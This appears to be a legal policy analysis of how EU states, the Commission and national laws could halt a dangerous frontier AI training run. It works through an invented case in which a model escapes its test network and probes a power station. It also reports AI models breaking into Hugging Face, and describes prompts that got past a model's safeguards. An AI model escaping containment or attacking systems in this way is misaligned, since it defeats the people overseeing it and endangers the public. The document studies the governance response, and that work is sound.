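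If the host country concludes that an investment is likely to harm security or public order, it must either impose conditions on the investment or prohibit it. It may prohibit an investment, or order the parties to undo a completed one, only if nothing else would deal with the risk. The regulation's examples of conditions include limits on access to sensitive technology, a duty to store certain data in the EU, and measures to keep the business running rather than halt it.

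The regulation does not require approval for greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business. An American laboratory could therefore build a data centre in State B without approval, unless State B had chosen to screen such projects. A government can also review investments that its national screening rules cover but that did not need prior approval. It can do so for at least 15 months and at most five years after completion. If State B extended its rules to new data centres, it could later investigate one that a foreign laboratory had opened and, in an extreme case, order the laboratory to give it up.

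### How serious must the threat be?

The Court of Justice set a high standard for blocking investments in *Xella* (C-106/22) in July 2023. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of building materials, wanted to buy a small company that quarried gravel, sand and clay. Xella's German parent belonged to a Luxembourg company, which belonged to a group based in Bermuda. Hungary blocked the purchase because it feared that foreign ownership would threaten the local supply of raw materials for construction.

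The Court ruled that the refusal breached freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to set up or buy businesses in other member states. A government can restrict that right on security grounds only if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest ...". The Court had accepted that a secure supply of oil, telecommunications or energy could be such an interest, but it did not treat local supplies of gravel the same way. Xella already bought about 90 per cent of the quarry's output, so the purchase would have changed little for other builders.

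The Court also found that the 2019 regulation did not cover the deal, because the buyer was an EU company even though its ultimate parent was not. The new regulation does cover purchases through EU subsidiaries that foreign investors control. Its preamble repeats the test from *Xella* and gives examples of serious risks, including risks to essential public services and to the survival of the population.

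A model that can disable power stations threatens a far more important interest than a shortage of gravel does. But the government would also have to show that the investment creates or increases the threat. If a Canadian pension fund bought a fifth of the hypothetical company and received no access to the model, the model would be just as dangerous as before, and a court could reasonably ask why the government had objected.

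### A training run without a transaction

Investment screening would be hard to use to stop an AI project, mainly because a training run is usually neither an investment nor a decision the company has to notify to the government. According to Camera dei Deputati's *Relazione in materia di poteri speciali per l'anno 2025*, the Italian government's annual report on its special powers, the procedure generally begins when investors notify the government of a deal. The government can open a case itself if someone fails to notify it, but only where notification was required.

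The invented company still has the same owners, is using its machines as it intended, and has not transferred the model to anyone. On these facts, State A could not start a screening procedure.

Under Italy's rule on changes of use, the government could argue that a company had put a strategic asset to a different use if it converted a data centre from ordinary cloud services to frontier training. The argument would depend on the data centre counting as a strategic asset, and would fail for a site that the company had built for training. The rule might fit better at the end of the project, if the company decided to turn a research model into a commercial product. A veto would then keep the model off the market, but the company could go on training it.

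Another part of the Italian law comes closer to regulating a company's daily operations. Companies that run 5G networks must submit an annual plan of the equipment and services they intend to buy. The government can approve the plan, attach conditions or veto it, and a committee can inspect the equipment afterwards. If a company breaks the conditions, the government can revoke its approval and prohibit the activities concerned.

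The government can extend this system by decree to other technologies that matter for cybersecurity, including cloud computing. If it added AI data centres, it could review chip purchases before a training run and ban a site from operating if it broke the government's conditions. This would be the most direct way to use the golden power to halt an AI project. But it would require a new decree, and a company that had already bought its chips and complied with every condition could finish its run.

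### Conditions on new money

Frontier developers need so much capital that they regularly sell new shares, often to investors outside the EU. Each sale could let a government impose conditions. Italy might set conditions similar to those at Pirelli, requiring a company to keep its weights in the EU, deny a new American investor access to them, and let government experts inspect its test environments.

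A condition forbidding training runs above a certain size would be easier to challenge. The new EU regulation defines a condition as a measure to resolve a harmful effect "arising from a foreign investment", and the danger from a training run does not normally come from the investor. The government's best argument would be that the company could not afford the run without the new money. That might persuade a court if the company was a small start-up about to spend a billion euros from an American fund, but not if it could pay for the run from its own revenue.

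A government could also veto the sale of shares and hope the company ran out of money. But the company might find a European investor or take out a loan. The Italian government could review the loan if a foreign lender took strategic assets as security, but an ordinary loan from a European bank would probably not be subject to screening.

Screening could also be too slow to stop the run. If the run had three weeks left and the company had already paid for its computing power, the company could finish it before the government's 45 days were over.

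### Keeping the model in the country

The golden power would be more useful for preventing a company from continuing a halted project abroad. ADVANT Nctm's *Golden Power* describes how Italy blocked a start-up's plan to share know-how with an investor controlled by the Chinese state. According to the Italian version of the note, the government relied on national security and defence even though the project was for civil aircraft. A government could use similar reasoning to block a contract that gave a foreign company a model's weights.

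The power can also apply within a corporate group. RPLT's *Golden power* explains that Italy extended its rules on transactions within a group to cover AI and several other technologies if a party outside the EU is involved. If an American company owned an Italian laboratory, the Italian government could therefore review the laboratory's transfer of a model to its parent company.

An engineer can copy weights to rented machines in Texas without giving them to anyone else. The company could argue that it still controlled the copy and that the owner of the machines had no right to use it. The rule also would not normally cover a transfer of the model from State A to State B, since both are in the EU. Export controls on the model would more clearly apply to the Texas copy, because they cover sending software abroad even when nobody buys it.

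### Duties from an earlier approval

Conditions attached to a deal can give a government power over a company long after the deal has closed, even without another transaction. In 2024, more than a year after it approved the Pirelli agreement, the Italian government opened proceedings over whether Sinochem had broken one of the conditions.

A government could prepare for an AI emergency in the same way. When it approved a foreign investment in a laboratory, it could require the company to report every time a model escaped from a test environment and to suspend that model until outside experts had examined it. If the company ignored this condition, the government could enforce it without proving that all frontier training was dangerous. The condition would be easiest to defend if the foreign investor had gained influence over the laboratory's security.

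French law provides unusually strong remedies for such a breach. In urgent cases, the economy minister can suspend an investor's voting rights, temporarily restrict the use of sensitive assets, and appoint a representative who can block company decisions that would harm national interests. If those assets included the model or the chips, restricting their use could stop a training run.

For the invented company, State A would have had to impose such a condition during an earlier funding round, when the company was smaller and its model less capable. At that point, the government would probably have worried more about losing the investor than about a training run several years away.

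## Would single market law let one member state halt AI training alone?

Without a foreign investment to review, State B would have to stop the training run under its ordinary national law, such as police or civil protection law. EU single market law would probably allow this if State B had good evidence about that particular model. State B would find it much harder to defend a ban on all frontier training. If it banned the sale of models that comply with the AI Act, it would probably lose in court.

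### When does EU law apply to a halt?

The EU treaties protect the free movement of goods, services and capital between member states, and companies' freedom to set up businesses in other member states. These rules do not normally apply to a situation confined to one country. A company that trained a model in its own building in its home country, with local money and for local customers, could not usually rely on these rules against its own government.

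Hardly any frontier project fits that description. In the invented case, the company comes from State A, so a halt restricts its freedom of establishment if it runs the data centre in State B itself, or a cross-border service if it rents the machines. Even a company based in State B could point to its planned customers abroad. In *Alpine Investments* (1995), the Netherlands had banned its financial firms from telephoning potential clients without their consent. The Court of Justice treated the ban as a restriction on services to other member states, but upheld it because it protected the reputation of the Dutch financial sector.

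Investors from outside the EU have weaker rights. An American fund can rely on the free movement of capital, which extends beyond the EU, but not on freedom of establishment. An American laboratory can largely avoid this problem by working through an Irish subsidiary, which has the same rights as any other Irish company.

State B would have an easier case if AI models counted as goods. In *Groenveld* (1979), the Court let the Netherlands forbid sausage makers to process horsemeat, because the ban covered production for both home and foreign customers and so was not a restriction on exports. A ban on training is also a ban on production. But AI companies mostly sell access over the internet, which is a service, and *Alpine Investments* shows that the Court is stricter about restrictions on services.

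### What would the government have to prove?

A state may restrict free movement to protect public policy (the basic rules of its society), public security or public health. The threat must be genuine and sufficiently serious. Hungary failed that test in *Xella* when it tried to protect its gravel supplies. The restriction must also be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary.

The classic case on public security is *Campus Oil* (1984), which *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law* (Huhta, 2023) describes in detail. Ireland's only working oil refinery was about to close, so a state company bought it. The government then made importers buy part of their oil from the refinery at government-set prices, usually above the market rate. Six oil traders sued. The Court accepted Ireland's defence because a country's institutions, essential services and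 "even the survival of its inhabitants" depended on oil.

A model that can switch off power stations threatens the same interests, so State B could cite *Campus Oil* in its favour. It would have to meet the three conditions the Court set:

- EU law must not already provide the necessary protection;
- the reasons must not be economic;
- the measure must be proportionate.

The company would argue that State B fails the first condition because the AI Act already deals with dangerous models. Ireland faced a similar objection in *Campus Oil* because the EU already had rules on oil shortages. The Court answered that those rules gave Ireland some guarantees but no "unconditional assurance" of supply. State B could make a similar argument about the AI Act, because the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. However, Huhta finds that the Court has since narrowed the defence and now cites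 *Campus Oil* mainly to explain how a government's case differs from it.

The second condition would matter if State B had its own AI industry. A government that stopped a foreign company's training run to help a domestic rival catch up would have no defence.

The Court of Justice also required clarity in *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000), a case that the Church of Scientology's Paris association brought against France. French law required prior approval for any foreign investment that might threaten public policy or public security, but did not define such investments further. The Court held that this breached legal certainty because investors could not tell when they needed approval. A national law requiring a permit for "any AI training that may endanger the public" would have the same defect, which a threshold based on computing power would remove.

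In the same judgment, the judges accepted that a government may need to approve an investment in advance, because money is hard to trace and block once it has entered the country. A model's weights are hard to recover once someone has copied them, so State B could defend a permit requirement by arguing that checking a training run afterwards would be too late.

The nearest precedent for an order against a single business is *Omega* (2004). The police authority in Bonn used its general powers to stop a company from running a game in which players shot at each other with laser guns. A British firm supplied the game and its equipment, so the ban restricted trade between member states. German courts considered simulated killing for entertainment an affront to human dignity. The Court of Justice upheld the ban even though other countries allowed the game, and noted that it covered only the version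 with human targets. Pinsent Masons' *German law can ban laserdrome game* explains that states have some discretion over when to invoke public policy, though they cannot define the concept alone.

State B therefore would not have to show that other governments share its view of the model. But like Bonn, it should forbid only the dangerous part of the business, so the company could, for example, keep using the data centre for smaller models.

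State B might also argue that it need not wait for scientific certainty. The Court accepted a version of this argument in a 2003 case about Danish restrictions on food with added vitamins. A state may act as a precaution if research leaves the extent of a risk uncertain, but it must assess the particular product in detail and cannot rely on a purely hypothetical danger. Denmark lost because it had refused foods on the ground that Danes had no nutritional need for the vitamins. Tests of saved copies of the model could provide the assessment that Denmark lacked.

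### Does the AI Act rule out national halts?

When an EU law fully harmonises a subject, states can no longer add their own restrictions, even for good reasons. Lawyers call this pre-emption. The AI Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on "the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act authorises them. Read literally, this would make State B's order unlawful from the start. Smuha also describes the Act as having this pre-emptive effect.

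But a recital only explains a law and cannot add to its binding articles. Article 1 applies the Act's harmonised rules to the sale, putting into service and use of AI systems, and to the "placing on the market" of general-purpose models. It does not mention development. Training an unreleased model thus seems to fall outside the harmonised field, which leaves it open to national law. The Act's research exemption, in Article 2(8), supports this reading.

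In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) concluded that the draft would fully harmonise the marketing of all AI systems, pre-empting national rules even for the many systems on which it placed no duties. A state could not, for example, keep a system off its market because of its carbon footprint without using a narrow treaty exception. They found the draft's effect on national rules about the use of AI unclear. They worked out the harmonised field from the draft's article on its subject matter. The same method applied to the final Act puts training outside that field.

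The company's best reply is that the EU has regulated dangerous training through Article 55, because the systemic risks that providers must reduce include those that stem from a model's development. The company could also argue that Article 88 leaves enforcement of the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission alone.

State B could answer that its police would be averting a danger under a general safety law, as they would at a chemical plant, rather than enforcing that chapter. Recital 9 gives this argument some support because it leaves room for national laws that limit the use of AI but fall outside the Act's scope or pursue other legitimate aims. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, so far as these are not specific to AI. A police law that applies equally to gas leaks and computers is similar. A national statute on frontier training would be much more vulnerable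 to challenge, because it would be specific to AI and aim at the same risks as the Act.

The Commission considers that developers' duties begin with the pre-training run. If the Court agreed, the Commission could supervise training more closely, but State B would have less freedom to stop it. If the Court instead held that the Act applies only from the moment of sale, influence over training would shift from the Commission to national governments. The worst outcome for safety would be if duties during training pre-empted national orders but the Commission could not enforce those duties until the model was on sale. The Court could avoid this by following its reasoning in *Campus Oil* and allowing national emergency orders wherever the Act provides no equivalent power.

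The Act's text would probably permit an order against one training run under general safety law. State B could also invoke the Act's exception for national security powers, subject to the Court's limits on what counts as national security.

### What may national authorities do under the Act itself?

The AI Act authorises some national action against dangerous AI systems. Each state has market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toys and machinery. They can act against applications built on a model, but not against the model itself.

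Suppose a firm in State B uses the company's finished model to build software that controls electricity substations. Under Article 79, State B's authority can evaluate the software if it has reason to believe the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the software breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the firm does not comply, the authority can provisionally ban the software from the national market and must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states.

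Those states and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified under the Act and every other state must take similar measures. If someone objects, the Commission reviews the ban under Article 81 and decides within six months of the original notification. It can extend the restriction to the whole EU or require State B to lift it.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous. A national authority can require the firm to remove the danger, but again the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Article 80 lets authorities reclassify a system that its maker has wrongly labelled as not high-risk.

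Article 76 also lets national authorities suspend or end real-world tests of AI systems on their territory, such as a trial of recruitment software on real applicants. This is the closest the Act comes to a national halt before sale, but it does not cover the training of a general-purpose model.

National authorities have a smaller role when a system and its underlying model come from the same developer, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over most such systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), national authorities keep their powers over some of these systems, including those in regulated products such as medical devices and those that manage critical infrastructure. For the rest, they can only send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a suspected breach. The AI Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

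If the invented company launched its own chatbot, State B's authority would normally have to make such a request. The authority could also ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers over the model. Neither route would help against a training run with three weeks left.

### Opt-outs, notification and the country-of-origin rule

If a court decided that the AI Act did cover training, State B could turn to the narrow opt-outs in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Paragraph 4 lets a state keep a rule it had before the EU harmonised the subject, for reasons such as public security or health. State B's police law is older than the AI Act, so it might qualify, but a new law on AI training would not.

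Paragraph 5 allows new national rules only to protect the environment or the working environment. The state must have new scientific evidence and a problem specific to its territory that arose after the EU law. Upper Austria tried to use this paragraph to ban genetically modified crops and animals. The Commission refused, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007 because the region had shown neither new evidence nor an unusual local problem. A model that can attack computers anywhere is hardly a problem specific to State B, and cyberattacks are not an environmental risk.

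Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to approve or reject either kind of rule, and can take up to six more in complex cases that pose no danger to human health. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. Under paragraphs 7 and 8, the Commission must consider changing the EU law if it approves an opt-out or if a new public health problem arises. Paragraph 9 lets the Commission or another state take a government that abuses the opt-outs directly to the Court of Justice. The safeguard clauses in paragraph 10 are faster, but legislators have to write them into each EU law. The AI Act's safeguard procedure covers systems but not training.

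A government that prefers to legislate must also consider a 2015 directive that requires states to send the Commission draft rules on products and online services and wait at least three months before adopting them. Italy sent in its national AI bill in 2024, and the Commission asked for changes to keep the bill in line with the AI Act. If a government adopts a rule without sending the required draft, a company can ask a court to disregard the rule.

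A ban on training might not count as a rule on a product or an online service, but a careful government would notify it anyway. The directive lets a government skip the waiting period for urgent public safety reasons that it could not have foreseen. An Italian decree-law adopted overnight would need that exception. An order against a single company needs no notification, because the directive covers only general rules.

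Once the model is on sale, the EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce also protects the company. Under it, an online service mainly has to follow the law of the state where its provider is based, so the company could sell access from State A under State A's rules, and State B could not normally add its own.

State B may still restrict "a given" online service for reasons such as public security or health. Before doing so, it must ask State A to act and must tell the Commission what it plans, although in urgent cases it can act first and explain afterwards. In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22, 2023), the Court held that this exception does not allow general rules for a whole category of services. Austria had required large communication platforms to set up procedures for handling illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, which all have their European headquarters in Ireland, successfully argued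 that Austria could not impose such duties on every platform based abroad.

State B could therefore block one dangerous chatbot from State A, but could not pass a law restricting all foreign chatbots. The directive does not protect an unreleased model, because the company is not yet using it to provide a service. It also does not protect a provider with no establishment in the EU.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

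The directive on electronic commerce does not cover data protection, and Italy has twice used data protection law to restrict a foreign chatbot without waiting for other governments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

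OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante conditionally suspended the ban. The conditions included age checks and ways for people to exercise their data rights (Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues, 2025, in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned at the end of April.

The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month public awareness campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in one state deals chiefly with that state's authority. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. But in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Dublin. The court held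 that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, even though it had lawfully opened the proceedings a month earlier.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before that date, but the court found no legal basis for this distinction. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. It also did not annul the emergency ban of 2023, which had ended long before.

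The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. It asked the two companies behind the service for information on 28 January. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website and ordered the companies to immediately stop processing those people's data.

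The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives several legal grounds: DeepSeek had not answered the main questions, its privacy policy was only in English and did not properly explain the legal basis for its use of data, it stored the data in China, and it had no representative in the EU. Unlike the ChatGPT ban, this order was "definitive" and had no end date, though the Garante reserved further decisions until it finished investigating. DeepSeek had no EU establishment either, so no other authority had a prior claim to the case.

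Both orders show that one state can cut off an AI service within days when an existing EU law allows its authority to do so. But neither order interrupted training, as OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep developing their models in America and China. People in other member states could also still use the chatbots.

### Could a data protection order stop a training run?

The GDPR might apply to training itself, because the text companies train models on nearly always contains personal data. One of the Garante's complaints against OpenAI was that it had started training without first identifying a legal basis for using such data. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so a company could not argue that the Act prevents a data protection authority from acting.

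Ireland has come closest to halting AI training on its own. In August 2024 its data protection authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model. X agreed to suspend the practice but could still train Grok on other data.

In the invented case, State A's data protection authority would normally lead, because the company has its seat there. State B's authority could use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which allows a provisional measure on its own territory for up to three months. If the training run had three weeks left, a ban on processing personal data could delay it for longer than that. But the ban would have to address an urgent threat to people's data rights. If State B's files showed that its real concern was power stations, a court could annul the order. The company might also avoid the ban by removing the personal data, though filtering a huge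 training set mid-run would be slow and imperfect.

### Moving the project to another member state

Whatever law State B used, its order would not stop the engineers from resuming training in State C with a saved copy of the model. Perez (2026) warns more generally in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Finding thousands of available chips might take weeks, but a company with several data centres could restart much sooner.

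A narrow order can sometimes have a wider effect. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone for more than two weeks. But OpenAI could block users in Italy and keep ChatGPT running elsewhere. A company that trains in several countries can likewise shut down one site and continue training at the others.

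State B could order the company to keep all saved copies in the country. EU law has restricted such requirements since 2019, but allows them for public security if they are proportionate. State B would therefore need the same evidence as for the halt.

Single market law would otherwise help the company leave, since it protects the company's right to set up in State C or rent machines there. State B could give State C's government its test results and ask it to act. But the AI Act requires other states to follow a justified national ban only when the AI system is on the market, so State C would have no duty to stop the training run.

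## Who could act faster in a crisis?

Engineers can send a saved copy of a model abroad in minutes, so a lawful order may come too late to stop a project. Recent emergency decisions give some idea of how long European authorities need to act. The table shows the number of days from the event or proposal that prompted each decision to the day it became binding.

| Decision | Starting point | Binding | Days |
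|---|---|---|---|
| EU: ban on RT | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 2 March 2022 | 6 |
| EU: gas-saving regulation | Commission proposal, 20 July 2022 | 9 August 2022 | 20 |
| EU: ban on returning Russian assets | Commission proposal, 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 |
| EU: first formal requests under the AI Act | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 34 |
| Germany: control of Gazprom Germania | Gazprom gives up the company, 31 March 2022 | 4 April 2022 | 4 |
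| Italy: order against ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 |
| Italy: industrial shutdown | Pandemic declared, 11 March 2020 | 23 March 2020 | 12 |
| Spain: industrial shutdown | Pandemic declared, 11 March 2020 | 30 March 2020 | 19 |
| Netherlands: Nexperia order | Disputed | 30 September 2025 | Unclear |

The counts depend heavily on the starting point. Russia had already cut gas deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline in mid-June 2022, eight weeks before the gas regulation took effect. Italy closed its factories a month after it found its first locally infected COVID-19 patient, but two days after the prime minister announced the closure.

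The response time for Nexperia could be counted as one day or more than three months, depending on which event is taken as the start. The United States tightened its export rules for subsidiaries of blacklisted companies the day before the Dutch order, but court papers show that American officials had raised concerns about Nexperia's Chinese chief executive in June. The Dutch government cited recent signs of mismanagement. The table also omits every crisis in which an authority considered acting but did not, so it probably makes both levels of government look quicker than they are.

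The AI Act figure is unfair to the Commission because it had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the figure also makes the Commission look faster, because the August requests may not have gone to OpenAI at all. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report that they went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission sent formal questions about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, ten to twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Stanciuc, it wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

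### An American order that took effect in Europe

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut Europeans off from two AI models with a single directive. Researchers had shown that carefully written prompts could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and might make it assist with cyberattacks. The department sent Anthropic an export control directive within days of the model's release, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The department did not publish the directive, but Anthropic says it required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all non-US nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

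The order needed no European government's consent. It worked abroad because Anthropic is an American company that controls access to its own models. A Commission spokesperson said such emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Earlier that month the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. If that access had begun, the order would have cut off a body the EU would want to consult in an AI crisis.

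In the invented case, State A is in the position of the United States. State A could order its company to switch off a model everywhere if its own law allowed this. However, the American directive restricted access to finished models and did not forbid training.

The directive was also blunt. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, so the two disabled models were not uniquely dangerous in this respect. More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions. On 30 June a small group of approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and on 1 July Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

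### What sets the pace

Speed depends less on how many people must approve a decision than on whether they agree. The president of Italy's data protection authority signed the ChatGPT order alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and his colleagues confirmed it later. The RT ban needed the agreement of all 27 governments, yet it took effect sooner after the event that prompted it than the ChatGPT order did.

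Authorities can also act faster if they already have the power they need. Germany took control of Gazprom Germania under an existing law, although lawyers doubted that the law fitted the case. The Council had to adopt a new regulation to cut gas use, and the planned 15 per cent cut was voluntary unless the Council declared an alert, which it never did. American legislators reacted quickly to the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, but their bill has no force until it becomes law. It would make developers of expensive models maintain the technical ability to shut them down.

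The right to be heard slows some decisions much more than others. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission must give an AI company at least 21 days to reply in writing before fining it, and the reply may run to 50 pages plus annexes. National authorities can often postpone the hearing when waiting would be dangerous.

EU law also sometimes allows authorities to act before hearing the party affected. The Court of Justice accepts that the Council may freeze a suspect's assets without a prior hearing, because a warning would let the suspect move the money. That reasoning would support a surprise order to secure a model's weights. It would be less convincing for an order not to launch a model, since the company could not defeat that order by hiding a copy.

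An authority also has to know about an incident before it can act. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Researchers did not make the May attack on RubyGems public until 11 September. Brando Benifei complained that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face incident "from a corporate blog".

Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

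Once officials know of an incident, they need people who can understand it. The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff when its powers began, and The Next Web reports that it had struggled to get access to some of those models. The European Commission convened the AI Act's scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. National police forces generally know less about AI than the AI Office, but they can act on evidence of a danger, without evidence of a breach of the Act.

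### Who carries out the order?

Finally, speed depends on access to the machines, and the EU relies on its member states for that access because the Commission has no police force. When the Council banned RT, broadcasters and internet providers in each country had to block it, and national authorities had to enforce the ban against those that did not.

Commission fines work in a similar way. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a fine on a company is enforced under the civil procedure of the state where it is collected. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and the Commission can then collect the fine as it would an ordinary debt under national law. Only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement, but national courts hear complaints about how officials carry it out.

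Article 299 covers only orders to pay money, so a bailiff could not use it to switch off the model if the invented company launched it despite an interim measure from the Commission. The Commission could fine the company for the underlying breach of the AI Act, but Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine. To stop the machines by force, a member state would have to use its own law or a court order.

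National governments therefore have a practical advantage even when the EU makes the decision. Commission officials would need State B's help to force their way into the data centre, while State B's police could enter whether or not the Commission agreed.

### Are national capitals always faster?

In the dated cases, the EU sometimes acted faster than a member state. It banned RT in six days, while Germany took four days to act on Gazprom Germania and Italy took ten to act on ChatGPT. The Council adopted the ban on returning Russian assets nine days after the Commission proposed it, though governments had been discussing the assets for months.

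National governments can act faster when the danger is at one site and an official can issue an order under an existing law. The EU can be faster when a measure has to apply in every member state at once, as the General Court accepted in the RT case.

The Commission's quickest tool for AI is the disputed interim measure in its 2026 regulation. The Commission can adopt it without a vote by governments or the Parliament. The commissioners do not have to meet, because they can adopt decisions in writing or authorise one commissioner to act for them. If they already had good evidence, they could probably forbid a launch within a day or two.

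The Commission has not yet acted nearly that fast under the AI Act. According to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September, 40 days after its powers began, that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December, it had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Its fastest measure also would not stop the training run.

### The first three days of the invented case

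Suppose State B has a police law like Germany's. At hour 0, staff at the data centre notice that the model has left its test network and is probing a power station's control systems, though nothing has broken yet.

The company could stop the model faster than any authority could. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. But suppose the invented company only promises to repair its test network, and keeps training because the run has three weeks left. The table shows what might happen next. The hours are all guesses, and the last column separates the steps that existing law supports from conjecture.

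| Hour | Step | Existing law or conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The data centre operator warns State B's cyber response team | Existing law requires a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident; such a quick call is conjecture |
| 7 | Specialists trace the attack to the model | Conjecture |
| 8 | The police authority decides on a pause without hearing the company first | Existing law, if the evidence shows a concrete danger |
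| 9 | Police enter, and technicians disconnect the model and stop the run | Existing law allows entry; the technicians' cooperation is conjecture |
| 12 | State B asks State A to secure the company's other copies | Existing law allows the request; State A's agreement is conjecture |
| 18 | The company asks a court in State B to suspend the order | Existing law; the result is conjecture |
| 24 | Governments and the Commission share information through the EU's crisis networks | Existing arrangements, with no power to stop the model |
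| 30 | The AI Office demands documents | Existing law, though the company may dispute that the Act covers training |
| 48 | The Commission forbids the model's launch | Conjecture, because the power is disputed and nobody has used it |
| 60 | The company starts loading a saved copy in State C | Conjecture |
| 72 | State C's police consider their own order | Existing law, if State C has a similar police law; whether they act is conjecture |

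The hour between the decision and the police's arrival could determine whether the halt works. Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up two bytes, the weights fill 5.6 terabytes. A connection that carries 100 gigabits per second could transfer them in:

5.6 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second ≈ 450 seconds

That is about seven and a half minutes. State B should therefore have the operator cut the model's outside connections before anyone tells the company about the order. But if the company sends a copy to its head office every night, the police will already be too late to keep the model in the country.

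State B's prosecutors might get around a reluctant government in State A. They could use a European Investigation Order, which most member states use to request evidence from one another, to ask State A's judicial authorities to secure the copies. Those authorities should decide on such an urgent request within 24 hours where practicable. However, the order requires a criminal investigation, and hacking offences normally require intent. Prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the model to attack a power station. Securing one copy as evidence would also not forbid the company from using another.

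The Commission might hear of the incident from State B before the company reported it. The code of practice that most leading developers have signed gives them up to five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. Since the power station still works, the company could follow the code without reporting anything to the AI Office during these three days.

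The court in State B would probably leave the order in force at first, because a few days' delay costs the company money while an attack on a power station could endanger lives. It would want better evidence if State B tried to extend the pause until outside experts had finished testing the model.

By hour 72, State C's police would need evidence that the copy was dangerous on their own territory. State B's records could save them many hours of investigation, but the company might argue that it had repaired the test network before restarting the run.
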